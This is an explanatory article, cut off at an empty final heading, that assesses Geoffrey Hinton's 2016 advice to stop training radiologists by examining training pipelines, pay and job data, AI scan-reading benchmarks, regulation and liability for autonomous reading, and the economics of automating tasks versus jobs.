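# Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, and why automating a task is different from automating a job

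## What Hinton said in 2016 and what happened to radiologists

In October 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The remark spread widely because Hinton had helped invent the neural networks behind deep learning and later won a Nobel Prize in Physics. It is now a standard example in debates about AI and employment. Much of the debate is about the difference between automating a task, where a machine does one activity within a job, and automating a job, where machines do so much of the work that employers need few people or none.

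A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images, advises other doctors on them and performs some image-guided procedures. A radiologic technologist usually operates the scanner, positioning the patient and taking the X-ray or CT scan. The radiologist then reads the scan, which means examining the image and reporting what it shows. News coverage sometimes confuses the two occupations. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) describe a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the headline contrasts that shortage with Hinton's advice about radiologists. The technologists' job pays a median of about $142,000 there and doesn't require a bachelor's degree.

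Reading scans looked like a natural target for deep learning. Older software for mammograms measured features engineers had chosen in advance, such as the shape or edges of a lump. A deep learning model learns which features matter from labelled examples, as *Deep learning in breast imaging* explains. In 2012 one such model, AlexNet, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Radiology, which the researcher Deena Mousa calls "a field optimized for human replacement" in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, offered the same kind of problem. The images were already digital, the work involved recognising patterns, and researchers could score a program against known answers.

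### The remark and its missing clause

Hinton spoke on 27 October 2016 at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, a conference at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-up companies, held the event. About 600 executives, investors, researchers and officials attended, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). Hinton shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two other pioneers of machine learning, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former student of his.

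*Is the singularity near*, an essay on a website that teaches magnetic resonance imaging, quotes Hinton's remark more fully than most accounts. Hinton compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff" but has not looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, "because it's going to get a lot more experience". Then he hedged, saying, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He added that he had also said this at a hospital, where it was not well received.

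Later writers often drop Hinton's hedge about ten years. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a study that tested AI on part of the British qualifying examination, quotes only the five years and treats the deadline as past. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, replaces the ten years with an ellipsis. The omission matters for scoring the forecast, since five years ran out in October 2021 and ten in October 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) makes the opposite error in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, giving the range as five years "or 10 at most", although Hinton set no upper limit.

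People in the audience remembered the moment differently. Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), an attendee's summary, describes the line as a joke Hinton often made and paraphrases it as a claim that the jobs would be gone in five years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was also there, recalls "extraordinary confidence" and no objection from the other speakers. In the longer transcription, Hinton's claim is narrower than Synced's paraphrase. He predicted that software would do better than radiologists and advised against training more of them, but did not say when the jobs would go.

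### From the forecast to the advice

Gans separates the prediction from the advice to stop training people. The prediction, as he puts it, was that AI would perform the diagnostic task and remove the need for a human there, and this fell within Hinton's expertise. The advice depended on many other things that did not. Gans's version of the prediction goes a step beyond Hinton's transcribed words, because a hospital can still require a doctor to read scans even if software reads them better.

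To get from better software to an end of training, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI will read scans better than radiologists within five to ten years.
2. Hospitals will let it read without a radiologist.
3. Reading scans is nearly the whole of a radiologist's job.
4. The number of scans will not rise enough to make up for the work that AI takes over.
5. People who start training today will practise mostly after the change.

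Hinton stated only the first of these. The rest are a reconstruction of what he would have had to assume for his advice to follow. His comment that there were "plenty of radiologists already" is close to the fourth, but it concerns the supply of doctors in 2016, not how many scans they would have to read later. It also gives some support to the fifth, since the existing radiologists could cover the wait if AI took ten years to arrive. In that remark, he didn't address whether hospitals would let software work alone or what else radiologists do all day. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*).

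Ajay Agrawal, the founder of Creative Destruction Lab, also spoke that day and offered a more general rule. He expected AI to make prediction much cheaper, which would raise demand for jobs that need judgment and lower it for jobs in which prediction is the required skill, the University of Toronto reported. Hinton's advice makes sense under that rule if radiology is almost entirely prediction, as the third premise assumes.

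### How long it takes to train a radiologist

The premise about trainees can be checked against the length of their training. In The New Republic in 2024, a radiology resident described the American route: four years of medical school after college, a year of general medicine, a four-year radiology residency, and a fellowship of one or two years in a subspecialty. That adds up to ten or eleven years, six or seven of them after the Match, the national system that assigns graduating medical students to residencies each March.

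A student who matched in radiology in March 2017, in the first round after Hinton spoke, would have started radiology training in mid-2018, completed the residency in 2022 and finished a fellowship in 2023 or 2024. A student who entered medical school in autumn 2017 will finish training in 2027 or 2028. If AI had taken over radiologists' work in 2021, neither would have practised before it did. If it had taken over in October 2026, the first would have practised for two or three years, and the second would still have been in training.

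So the premise holds given Hinton's dates, and it would still hold if the change came much later. If the change came in 2036, a decade later than his longer estimate, the student who matched in 2017 would still work more years after it than before it, assuming a thirty-year career.

The same arithmetic makes the advice harmful to follow if any other premise is false. Programmes offered 1,099 diagnostic radiology places in the 2018 Match, according to the Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR). Had they stopped admitting people in 2017, the supply of new specialists would have stopped from about 2023, and restarting would have taken six or seven years to produce any more. A mistaken forecast would therefore do more harm to a country that closed its programmes than to a student who avoided radiology and lost one career option.

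### Numbers, places and pay

American programmes did not stop training radiologists. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the health economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez in a news interview. This is an expert's estimate, and the article cites no census for it. Growth has been much faster at the Mayo Clinic, a large medical system based in Minnesota. Lohr reported in May 2025 that its radiology staff had grown 55% since the forecast, to more than 400. Mayo is wealthy and can recruit from other hospitals, so its growth is weak evidence about the national total. But Mayo hired more radiologists while using AI heavily. It was running more than 250 AI models at the time of Lohr's report, and radiology and cardiology were the largest users.

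The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, forecast that the supply of radiologists would grow by 26% over the next 30 years, according to Stempniak in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. This is a projection of supply, so citing it as growth in demand or as growth that has already happened would be a mistake.

Hinton's advice was to stop training radiologists, so the number of residency places bears on it most directly. Programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Mousa describes this figure as covering all radiology specialties, but the Match results in AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, list it under diagnostic radiology alone. The diagnostic figure for 2026 is 1,239. Including interventional radiology, the branch that treats patients through image-guided procedures, the 2026 total is 1,478, 5%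 more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

Programmes make these decisions well ahead of need. The residents announced in UMass Chan's *Radiology Residency Match 2026* (2026) will start in the department in July 2027 and finish their four-year residency in 2031. In Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), Francis Deng, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins who studies the Match, suggested that programmes are expanding because they expect the current shortage to last and have enough scans coming in to teach more people.

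Pay has risen too, although the published figures are easy to confuse. Articles give both $520,000 and $571,000 as the average for 2025. Both come from annual surveys of doctors by Medscape, a medical news company, but from different editions. Becker's ASC Review's *How the highest-paid physician specialties have changed since 2015* (2025) gives the lower figure, from the edition released in April 2025. That edition covers income from 2024, according to The DO's *What physicians got paid in 2024* (2025). Medscape changed the figure to $526,000 that July, as Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology* noted. Stempniak reported the higher figure, from the 2026 edition, in *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiologists now earn more than radiologists or plastic surgeons* (2026)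 confirms that this edition covers income from 2025. By coincidence, a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, produced almost the same number a year earlier (Allegretto, *Doximity*, 2025).

| Survey | Year of the income or responses | Average for US radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Medscape 2025, first release | 2024 | $520,000 |
| Medscape 2025, revised | 2024 | $526,000 |
| Medscape 2026 | 2025 | $571,000 |
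| Doximity 2025 | 2024 | $571,749 |

Medscape's samples are small, with about 220 radiologists in the 2025 edition and 177 in the 2026 edition, so the exact rise from one year to the next deserves little weight, but the upward direction is clearer. Medscape found radiologists' pay up 9% in the 2026 edition, compared with 3% for all physicians, and Doximity reported growth of 6.6% for 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* (2026). Mousa puts average income in the 2025 survey 48% above its 2015 level, before adjusting for inflation.

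Employers are also struggling to hire. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that RadBoard, a recruiting platform for radiologists, counted 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Postings are an imperfect measure of vacancies. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* (2026) shows that some are recruiters' advertisements for temporary cover, and RadBoard, which makes its money from recruitment, has a financial interest in a tight market.

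Pay and unfilled jobs are still better evidence against the advice than the headcount is. The number of radiologists would have grown for some years even if demand had collapsed, because people already in training would have kept qualifying. But pay should then have stagnated and jobs become hard to find. This evidence also counts against Hinton's claim that there were already plenty of radiologists.

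### Whether the forecast put students off

Hinton's warning could plausibly have frightened some students away from radiology, and anecdotes suggest it did. The resident quoted in The New Republic, who was in college when Hinton spoke, knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions.

Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a much larger claim. He writes that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places in 2020 because students had come to see the field as too risky. But *A 15-Year Analysis of International Medical Graduates Matching Into Diagnostic Radiology Residency* (2020), a study of Match data, reports that US medical graduates took 69.2% of the filled places that year, and graduates of osteopathic schools, which are also American, took another 15.1%. Wachter's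 figure may describe only the places that begin straight after medical school. In 2026, these made up about one in eight diagnostic places, and graduates with the MD, the standard US medical degree, took only 55% of them, according to Residency Programs List's *Radiology-diagnostic Residency*.

The study's longer series also makes it hard to blame Hinton. US medical graduates took 89.7% of filled places in 2006, so the fall in their share is measured from a decade before his remark. The lowest recent fill rate was 86.7%, in 2015. By 2020, when the forecast was well known, programmes filled 97.3% of their places.

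The number of people applying for the main group of diagnostic places peaked at 2,014 in 2023, seven years after Hinton spoke, and then fell to 1,759 in 2025, according to Radiology Business, and to 1,741 in 2026, according to AuntMinnie. Deng guessed that applications fell partly because only about two thirds of applicants had won a place in 2023, which may have discouraged weaker candidates, and partly because students were unsure what AI would do to the specialty. He linked that uncertainty to publicity about newer AI models that handle images as well as text. Match data can't separate these causes because they record only what students chose. Programmes still had more candidates than places in 2026, when the 1,741 applicants competed for 1,083 places.

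## Whether AI reads scans better than radiologists, and whether it may read alone

Even if Hinton was right about the software, hospitals could have kept hiring radiologists, because good software is of limited use to a hospital that can't let it work alone. The first two premises therefore need separate tests. The first is that AI will read scans better than radiologists, and "better" can mean at least three things. A model may be more accurate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. It may be more accurate on ordinary patients in a hospital that had no part in building it. Or it may be safe enough for autonomous reading, where software issues a result and no physician reads that scan. Better accuracy on a benchmark is the easiest to show, but it doesn't establish the other two.

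### Sensitivity, specificity and rare diseases

Researchers usually score a reader, human or machine, on two measures. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with a condition whom the reader correctly identifies. Specificity is the percentage of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. Suppose 10,000 women have screening mammograms and 50 of them have cancer. A reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will catch 45 cancers and miss 5. It will clear 8,955 of the 9,950 women without cancer and wrongly flag the other 995.

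Only about 4% of the 1,040 women the reader flags have cancer. On a benchmark with equal numbers of sick and healthy women, about 90% of the women it flagged would have cancer. The figure is lower in the screening clinic because a smaller share of the women there have cancer, even though the reader performs equally well in both settings.

Negative results look far more reliable, since only 5 of 8,960 are wrong, or about one in 1,800. Much of that is because cancer is so rare that calling every mammogram normal without looking would be wrong only once in 200 times. A low error rate among negative results is therefore weak evidence that a model reads well, unless its sensitivity is also known.

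Many models give each scan a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often summarise their performance with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random scan with the condition than to a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

### From pneumonia to the whole abdomen

In 2017, the year after Hinton's forecast, developers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on a benchmark of chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists, according to Mousa. They had trained it on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it could classify a new one in under a second on a single consumer graphics card.

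But pneumonia is only one finding on one type of image. A radiologist reporting the same X-ray also looks for broken ribs, a collapsed lung or a suspicious lump, and has to say what matters for this patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models by the time Mousa wrote in 2025, but most of these also detected a single finding or condition in one type of image. Hospitals can run dozens of them on one platform and still get a list of separate answers instead of a description of the scan. About 60% of the models dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American imaging.

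Newer models cover much more. In September 2026, *Science* published a paper on RADAR, a model that checks contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scans for 146 findings across 18 anatomical structures. Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital at Zhejiang University developed it. According to the paper's abstract, they trained it on more than 400,000 examinations and the reports doctors had already written about them, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

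RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 at the hospital that helped develop it, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an enthusiastic article from a Chinese technology outlet. Its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists it was compared with, who came from 14 hospitals. This is much better evidence for Hinton's premise than CheXNet was, although it covers only one region of the body and one type of scan.

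It also fits the reason Hinton gave, that software would get "a lot more experience". A senior doctor at the Zhejiang hospital needs 20 to 30 minutes to read one abdominal CT. Reading 400,000 scans at 20 minutes each would take one doctor about 65 years of full-time work.

### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

Training a model on more scans helps less when they all come from one place. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, so a model that is right 90% of the time where it was built might be right only 70% of the time elsewhere.

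A model learns whatever separates sick patients from healthy ones in its training images, and some of those differences have nothing to do with disease. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model may learn to associate portable X-rays with pneumonia. That association is useless or misleading at a hospital that uses its machines differently. Hospitals also differ in their scanners and how they record diagnoses.

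Developers add to the problem because they tend to train models without blurred or badly angled images, or cases where experts disagreed about the diagnosis. This leaves the models poorly prepared for the hard cases that come up in practice. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. Testing often fails to catch such errors before approval. Among the models from 2024 whose developers gave the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

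A 20-point drop is among the worst results, however, and some recent models stay accurate at new hospitals. RADAR's average AUC was about 0.895 at eight outside centres, barely below its score where it was developed, although each centre tested only some of the 146 findings. Merlin, a Stanford model for abdominal CT, performed as well on more than 44,000 scans from other sites, its developers said in AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*. Both teams used existing hospital scans, which can show whether a model works on unfamiliar patients and equipment, but not what happens when doctors start to rely on it.

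### General-purpose models on hard cases

The models behind popular chatbots were not built for radiology, but doctors and patients now show them scans. In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India published *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a deliberately difficult test for these models (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). It contains 50 X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with a single diagnosis that an expert could reach from the imaging alone. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each tried to name the diagnoses, earning one point for an exact answer and half a point for a partly correct one.

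The radiologists averaged 83%, the trainees 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%. A month earlier, Morton had reported in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* that the best model in another study was on par with expert radiologists on quiz cases from the Radiological Society of North America. The two studies tested different models on different cases.

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees on the 50 cases used to test GPT-5, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). It scored 51% in a single run through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface, where it was set to reason at length.

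The second version of the test, from mid-2026, compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best model on raw accuracy, again Gemini 3 Pro, came close to the radiologists. On the main score, which also accounts for confidence, the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758.

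For the main score, a model diagnoses each case and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. Full points must be ten per case if 200 cases add up to 2,000. "I don't know" scores zero, and less confident diagnoses presumably gain or lose fewer points.

A model that got 120 cases right and 80 wrong, always with full confidence, would earn 1,200 points, lose 800 and finish with 400. If another model got the same 120 right but declined to answer 50 of the others, it would lose 300 points and finish with 900. Both would have an accuracy of 60%, but a hospital could use the second far more safely, because it could send the 50 unanswered cases to a doctor. Several of the real models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

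These scores show the gap as of mid-2026. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so it may have narrowed. A harder test from October 2026 used some models of the same generation. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, that doctors had chosen because they expected AI to fail on them. The best systems passed eight. Because the cases were chosen this way, the results reveal little about how AI performs on ordinary scans. The grading also covered treatment plans as well as diagnoses, and the results include no doctors' scores for comparison.

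All seven AI systems failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same second fracture. A hospital that used one to check another would therefore get less protection than it might expect.

A model may answer a question about a scan correctly without relying on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the right answer was the opposite. Four systems that did use the image still gave the same answer, now wrong, to about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. One model answered yes to every question. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The results may not apply to the strongest commercial models, but they give hospitals a reason to ask for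 more evidence than a benchmark score.

### What a model needs before it can read alone

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that reads scans alone more strictly than software that assists a doctor. It has a separate route for assistive tools, which mark scans, sort them or draft reports, while a physician reads the scan and signs off. Mousa explains that the makers of assistive tools only have to show that their products perform as well as those already on the market. Makers of autonomous tools must also show that the software will reject scans that are blurred, come from an unusual scanner or are of a kind it can't read reliably. The FDA requires more of them because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

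The second version of Radiology's Last Exam measures something close to that requirement, and general-purpose models trailed radiologists most clearly on that measure. The rules therefore address, at least partly, a remaining weakness in the technology.

IDx-DR is one of the few systems the FDA has cleared to work without a physician, but only for a narrow use. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye, which isn't a radiologist's work. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease. The software needs two photographs centred on the macula, the middle of the retina, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

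Clearance alone isn't enough for AI to read scans by itself, because someone has to pay when the software is wrong. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients in the same way. Mousa quotes standard contract language under which "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". One insurer, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors, provided they followed the FDA's conditions. Other vendors could make the same promise if they were confident enough in their products to bear the losses.

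In 2026 the FDA advanced some radiology products that assist radiologists. It cleared DeepHealth's software for marking suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). In June, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that the agency had given that designation to Aidoc's First Read, a program that drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up review but doesn't permit sale, and First Read was still investigational at the end of November.

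Europe went further on 2 September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certificate for software that can close a breast screening case with no radiologist looking at it. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first such approval anywhere. The software may report only mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal, and only in organised screening programmes, not for women with symptoms. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining scans. European programmes have two readers for each mammogram, and Vara estimates that about 97% turn out normal, so even this limited permission could remove a lot of work. But Constantin points out that Vara's headline study tested a different way of using the software.

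### The argument for replacing some readers now

Some hospital executives think that regulators are the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, a physician, runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said in March 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that he expected "major savings" from having AI do the first reading of mammograms and X-rays.

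Under this plan, radiologists would check only the scans that the software found abnormal, and more women could be screened. David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same panel that such technology was already a great success at his network, according to Slashdot (2026).

The plan is most attractive for low-risk patients with negative results. In the mammogram example above, radiologists would read 1,040 scans instead of 10,000, and only about one in 1,800 of the women the software cleared would have cancer. But no doctor would see the scans of the five women whose cancers it missed. Radiologists miss cancers too, so the plan would make screening worse only if the software missed more than they do. To find out, a hospital would have to measure the software's sensitivity on its own patients. The one-in-1,800 rate isn't enough to judge by, since it is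 low mostly because cancer is rare.

Radiologists reacted sharply. Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful in a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Rishi Seth, a radiologist and executive at Rad AI, which makes AI for radiology, gave the fullest reply. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, he argues that radiologists weigh a finding against a patient's history and earlier scans, whereas software that only detects abnormalities does not.

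Seth also doubts the savings, because radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs. That objection is weak, since even a small share of a large hospital system's budget is a lot of money. The point about responsibility is stronger, because if no radiologist signs the report, the hospital, the referring doctor and the vendor can each blame another. Vendors currently disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. Even so, Seth thinks it "highly likely" that autonomous reading will become viable once the testing and legal arrangements exist. Seth and Katz disagree mostly about whether it is viable already.

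### The two premises at five and ten years

By October 2021, five years after Hinton spoke, AI did not read scans better than radiologists in general. It could beat them on narrow tasks such as detecting pneumonia, but most products still answered only one question each in 2025, and in September of that year the best general-purpose model on Radiology's Last Exam scored well below radiology trainees. By October 2026, the claim that AI read scans better was partly true. RADAR had outscored most of the radiologists it was compared with on abdominal CT, and the best general-purpose models had nearly matched radiologists' raw accuracy on a difficult benchmark. But those general-purpose models still made too many confident mistakes, and strong results on some types of scan don't prove superiority on all of them. Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong, and the ten years he allowed as a hedge were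 much closer.

The premise that hospitals would let AI read scans without a radiologist held up less well. It was false after five years and true only in limited cases after ten. Vara's certificate came less than eight weeks before the ten years ended, and under it radiologists still read every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. In the United States, Katz was still asking for permission in 2026. According to 新智元, even the head of radiology at the Zhejiang hospital that helped build RADAR, Xiao Wenbo, wants doctors to read each scan before they look at the software's answer, so that younger doctors learn to manage without it.

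## Why automating scan reading need not reduce the number of radiologists

Even if hospitals could let software read every scan alone, they would need fewer radiologists only if reading takes up most of the job and doctors don't order enough extra scans to fill the time saved. Hinton's advice assumes both, which are the third and fourth premises of the argument.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this approach to explain how computers had changed American employment. Computers replaced workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and made workers more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and dealing with other people. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a model of the whole economy on the same idea, which Restrepo (2023) reviews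 in *Automation*. In their model, machines replace workers in some tasks, but lower costs raise output and the demand for labour in the remaining tasks, so employment can rise or fall.

Autor has also argued that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a 2022 review of social science research). His example is Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

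Similarly, a scan helps a patient only if a doctor orders the right one, someone reads it correctly and the result reaches the treating doctor in time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time. Perfect reading software would raise that to 81%. Delivering every result in time would then add 9 percentage points, compared with 8 without the software, so the remaining human work would become slightly more valuable.

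In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that when machines take over part of a job, workers can spend more time on the remaining tasks and do them better, so their income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace. But their result concerns income under partial automation, and an employer could pay each radiologist more and still hire fewer of them.

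The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that a list of tasks can describe a job completely. In a June 2025 comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Narayanan wrote that he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. That September, Radiology's Last Exam identified one such task, naming difficult diagnoses. This exception doesn't undermine Narayanan's more general point that few people think automating each task on a list would automate their own job, but they find the idea plausible for jobs they know less well.

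### How much of the day goes on reading

In autumn 2012 a trained observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013) reported that the radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. Preparing and monitoring scans took 12.7% and image-guided procedures 10.9%, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. They also taught, went to meetings and advised other doctors. Colleagues interrupted them about six times an hour, often with questions that only an on-site radiologist could answer.

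The 36% figure is probably too low for many radiologists. The observer watched only day shifts and included personal time, which made up 7.1% of the day, as Yee (2013) reported in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*. Excluding personal time raises reading to 39% of the work. Excluding procedures, which some radiologists never perform, raises it to 44%.

Other estimates are even higher. In a 2009 survey of hospital workloads described by HealthManagement, radiologists spent about 32% of their time on activities that couldn't be counted as reports, leaving 68% for those that could. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025), a radiologist at Stanford, estimates that performing and interpreting scans together take 66.7%. This figure is also rough, because he averaged the Vancouver results with those of a study that followed a single trainee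 specialist.

All of these figures come from hospitals. Remote work has become an integral part of radiology departments, according to ACR's *Chapter Champions*, and a reader of Mousa's article noted that many radiologists now work entirely from home, with almost no patient contact. Reading scans is nearly the whole job for these remote radiologists, though not for those in the Vancouver study.

Work that software can't do may go to other specialists instead of radiologists. *Prediction Machines*, by Gans and his co-authors, listed five roles that people would keep, at least for a while: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the software's output, training the software on new technologies and overruling it. According to the book, radiologists would have a future only if they were better placed than other specialists to fill these roles.

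### How many extra scans would keep everyone employed

The effect on staffing can be worked out from the task share, which is the fraction of a radiologist's time that reading takes. Call this fraction *s*, and suppose that software makes reading *g* times as fast. The labour needed for each scan, as a fraction of what it was before, is then

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*

With *s* = 0.36, doubling the speed of reading would cut labour per scan to 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 of its original level. A hospital could then handle 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many scans with the same staff, so a 22% rise in scans would keep every radiologist employed. If software did all the reading, labour per scan would fall to 0.64, and the hospital would need 56% more scans to keep the same staff.

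| Radiologist | Share of time spent reading | Extra scans needed if reading is twice as fast | Extra scans needed if software does all the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver hospital study | 0.36 | 22% | 56% |
| Langlotz's average, including procedures | 0.67 | 50% | about 200% |
| Remote reader (illustrative) | 0.95 | 90% | 1,900% |

The last row amounts to twenty times as many scans, which no health system is likely to order. The same software could therefore leave a hospital department fully staffed but put most remote readers out of work.

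The formula assumes that a radiologist's other tasks grow in line with the number of scans. That is reasonable for checking requests or phoning a surgeon about a result, but less so for teaching and meetings. If the other tasks stayed fixed in total and reading became twice as fast, the number of scans would have to double to keep the same staff, instead of rising by 22%. If software also did all the reading, a department like those in Vancouver would need only 64% of its radiologists, however many scans it did.

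Technology can also reduce radiologists' other work. When the Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center replaced film with digital images, doctors elsewhere in the hospital could look at scans on their own screens. Their rate of in-person consultation with radiologists fell by 82% for ordinary X-rays and 44% for cross-sectional scans such as CT, even though the number of scans rose (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1999, *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists*). Some of that contact moved to electronic messages.

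Langlotz allows for this by estimating how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks. In his estimates, having AI draft reports cuts reading time by 20%, and letting software close normal cases removes half of mammograms and 40% of X-rays from radiologists' lists. Together, the 15 uses reduce radiologists' hours by 33% over five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Langlotz used his own judgment where he found no published evidence.

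Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than offset a 33% cut in radiologists' hours, but his figures don't quite support that. Keeping the same staff would require about 49% more scans in five years. He notes that the number of cross-sectional scans nearly doubled over the past decade, but at that pace it would grow by only about 41% in five years, and radiologists' total hours would fall by around 5%. However, he considers 33% to be near the upper end of what is likely, because few organisations will adopt every tool. At the low end of his range, 16% more scans would be enough to keep the same staff.

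### Whether cheaper reading creates its own demand

If faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, the number of scans can grow even without an ageing population. Economists use the term "Jevons paradox" for cases where using an input more efficiently raises demand so much that total use of the input grows. The term comes from William Stanley Jevons, who made this argument about coal in 1865. Here, the input is radiologists' time.

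The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* suggests that more efficient radiology could become cheaper, allowing more people to use it. How much use would rise depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the number of scans for each 1% change in price.

Suppose radiologists' pay makes up a fraction *k* of the price of a scan, wages stay the same and hospitals pass on all their savings. Software that cuts radiologists' labour per scan by 1% then lowers the price by *k*%. If the elasticity of demand for scans is *e*, the number of scans rises by *e* × *k*%. That exceeds the 1% of labour saved only if *e* is greater than 1/*k*.

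If radiologists' pay is, say, 30% of the price of a scan, the price elasticity of demand must be above 3.3 for lower prices to create more jobs for them. A 3% price cut would have to increase the number of scans by more than 10%. That seems unlikely, because the doctors who order scans don't pay for them and insured patients usually pay only part of the cost. Lower prices alone are therefore a weak reason to expect more radiologist jobs.

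Shorter waits may increase demand for scans more than lower prices do. Mousa reports that when hospitals went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 hours to 35 for those admitted. A report that arrives three days later is often useless to a doctor treating an emergency, so shortening the wait can create uses that a lower price would not. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became a common choice as results came back faster.

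### What happened when hospitals gave up film

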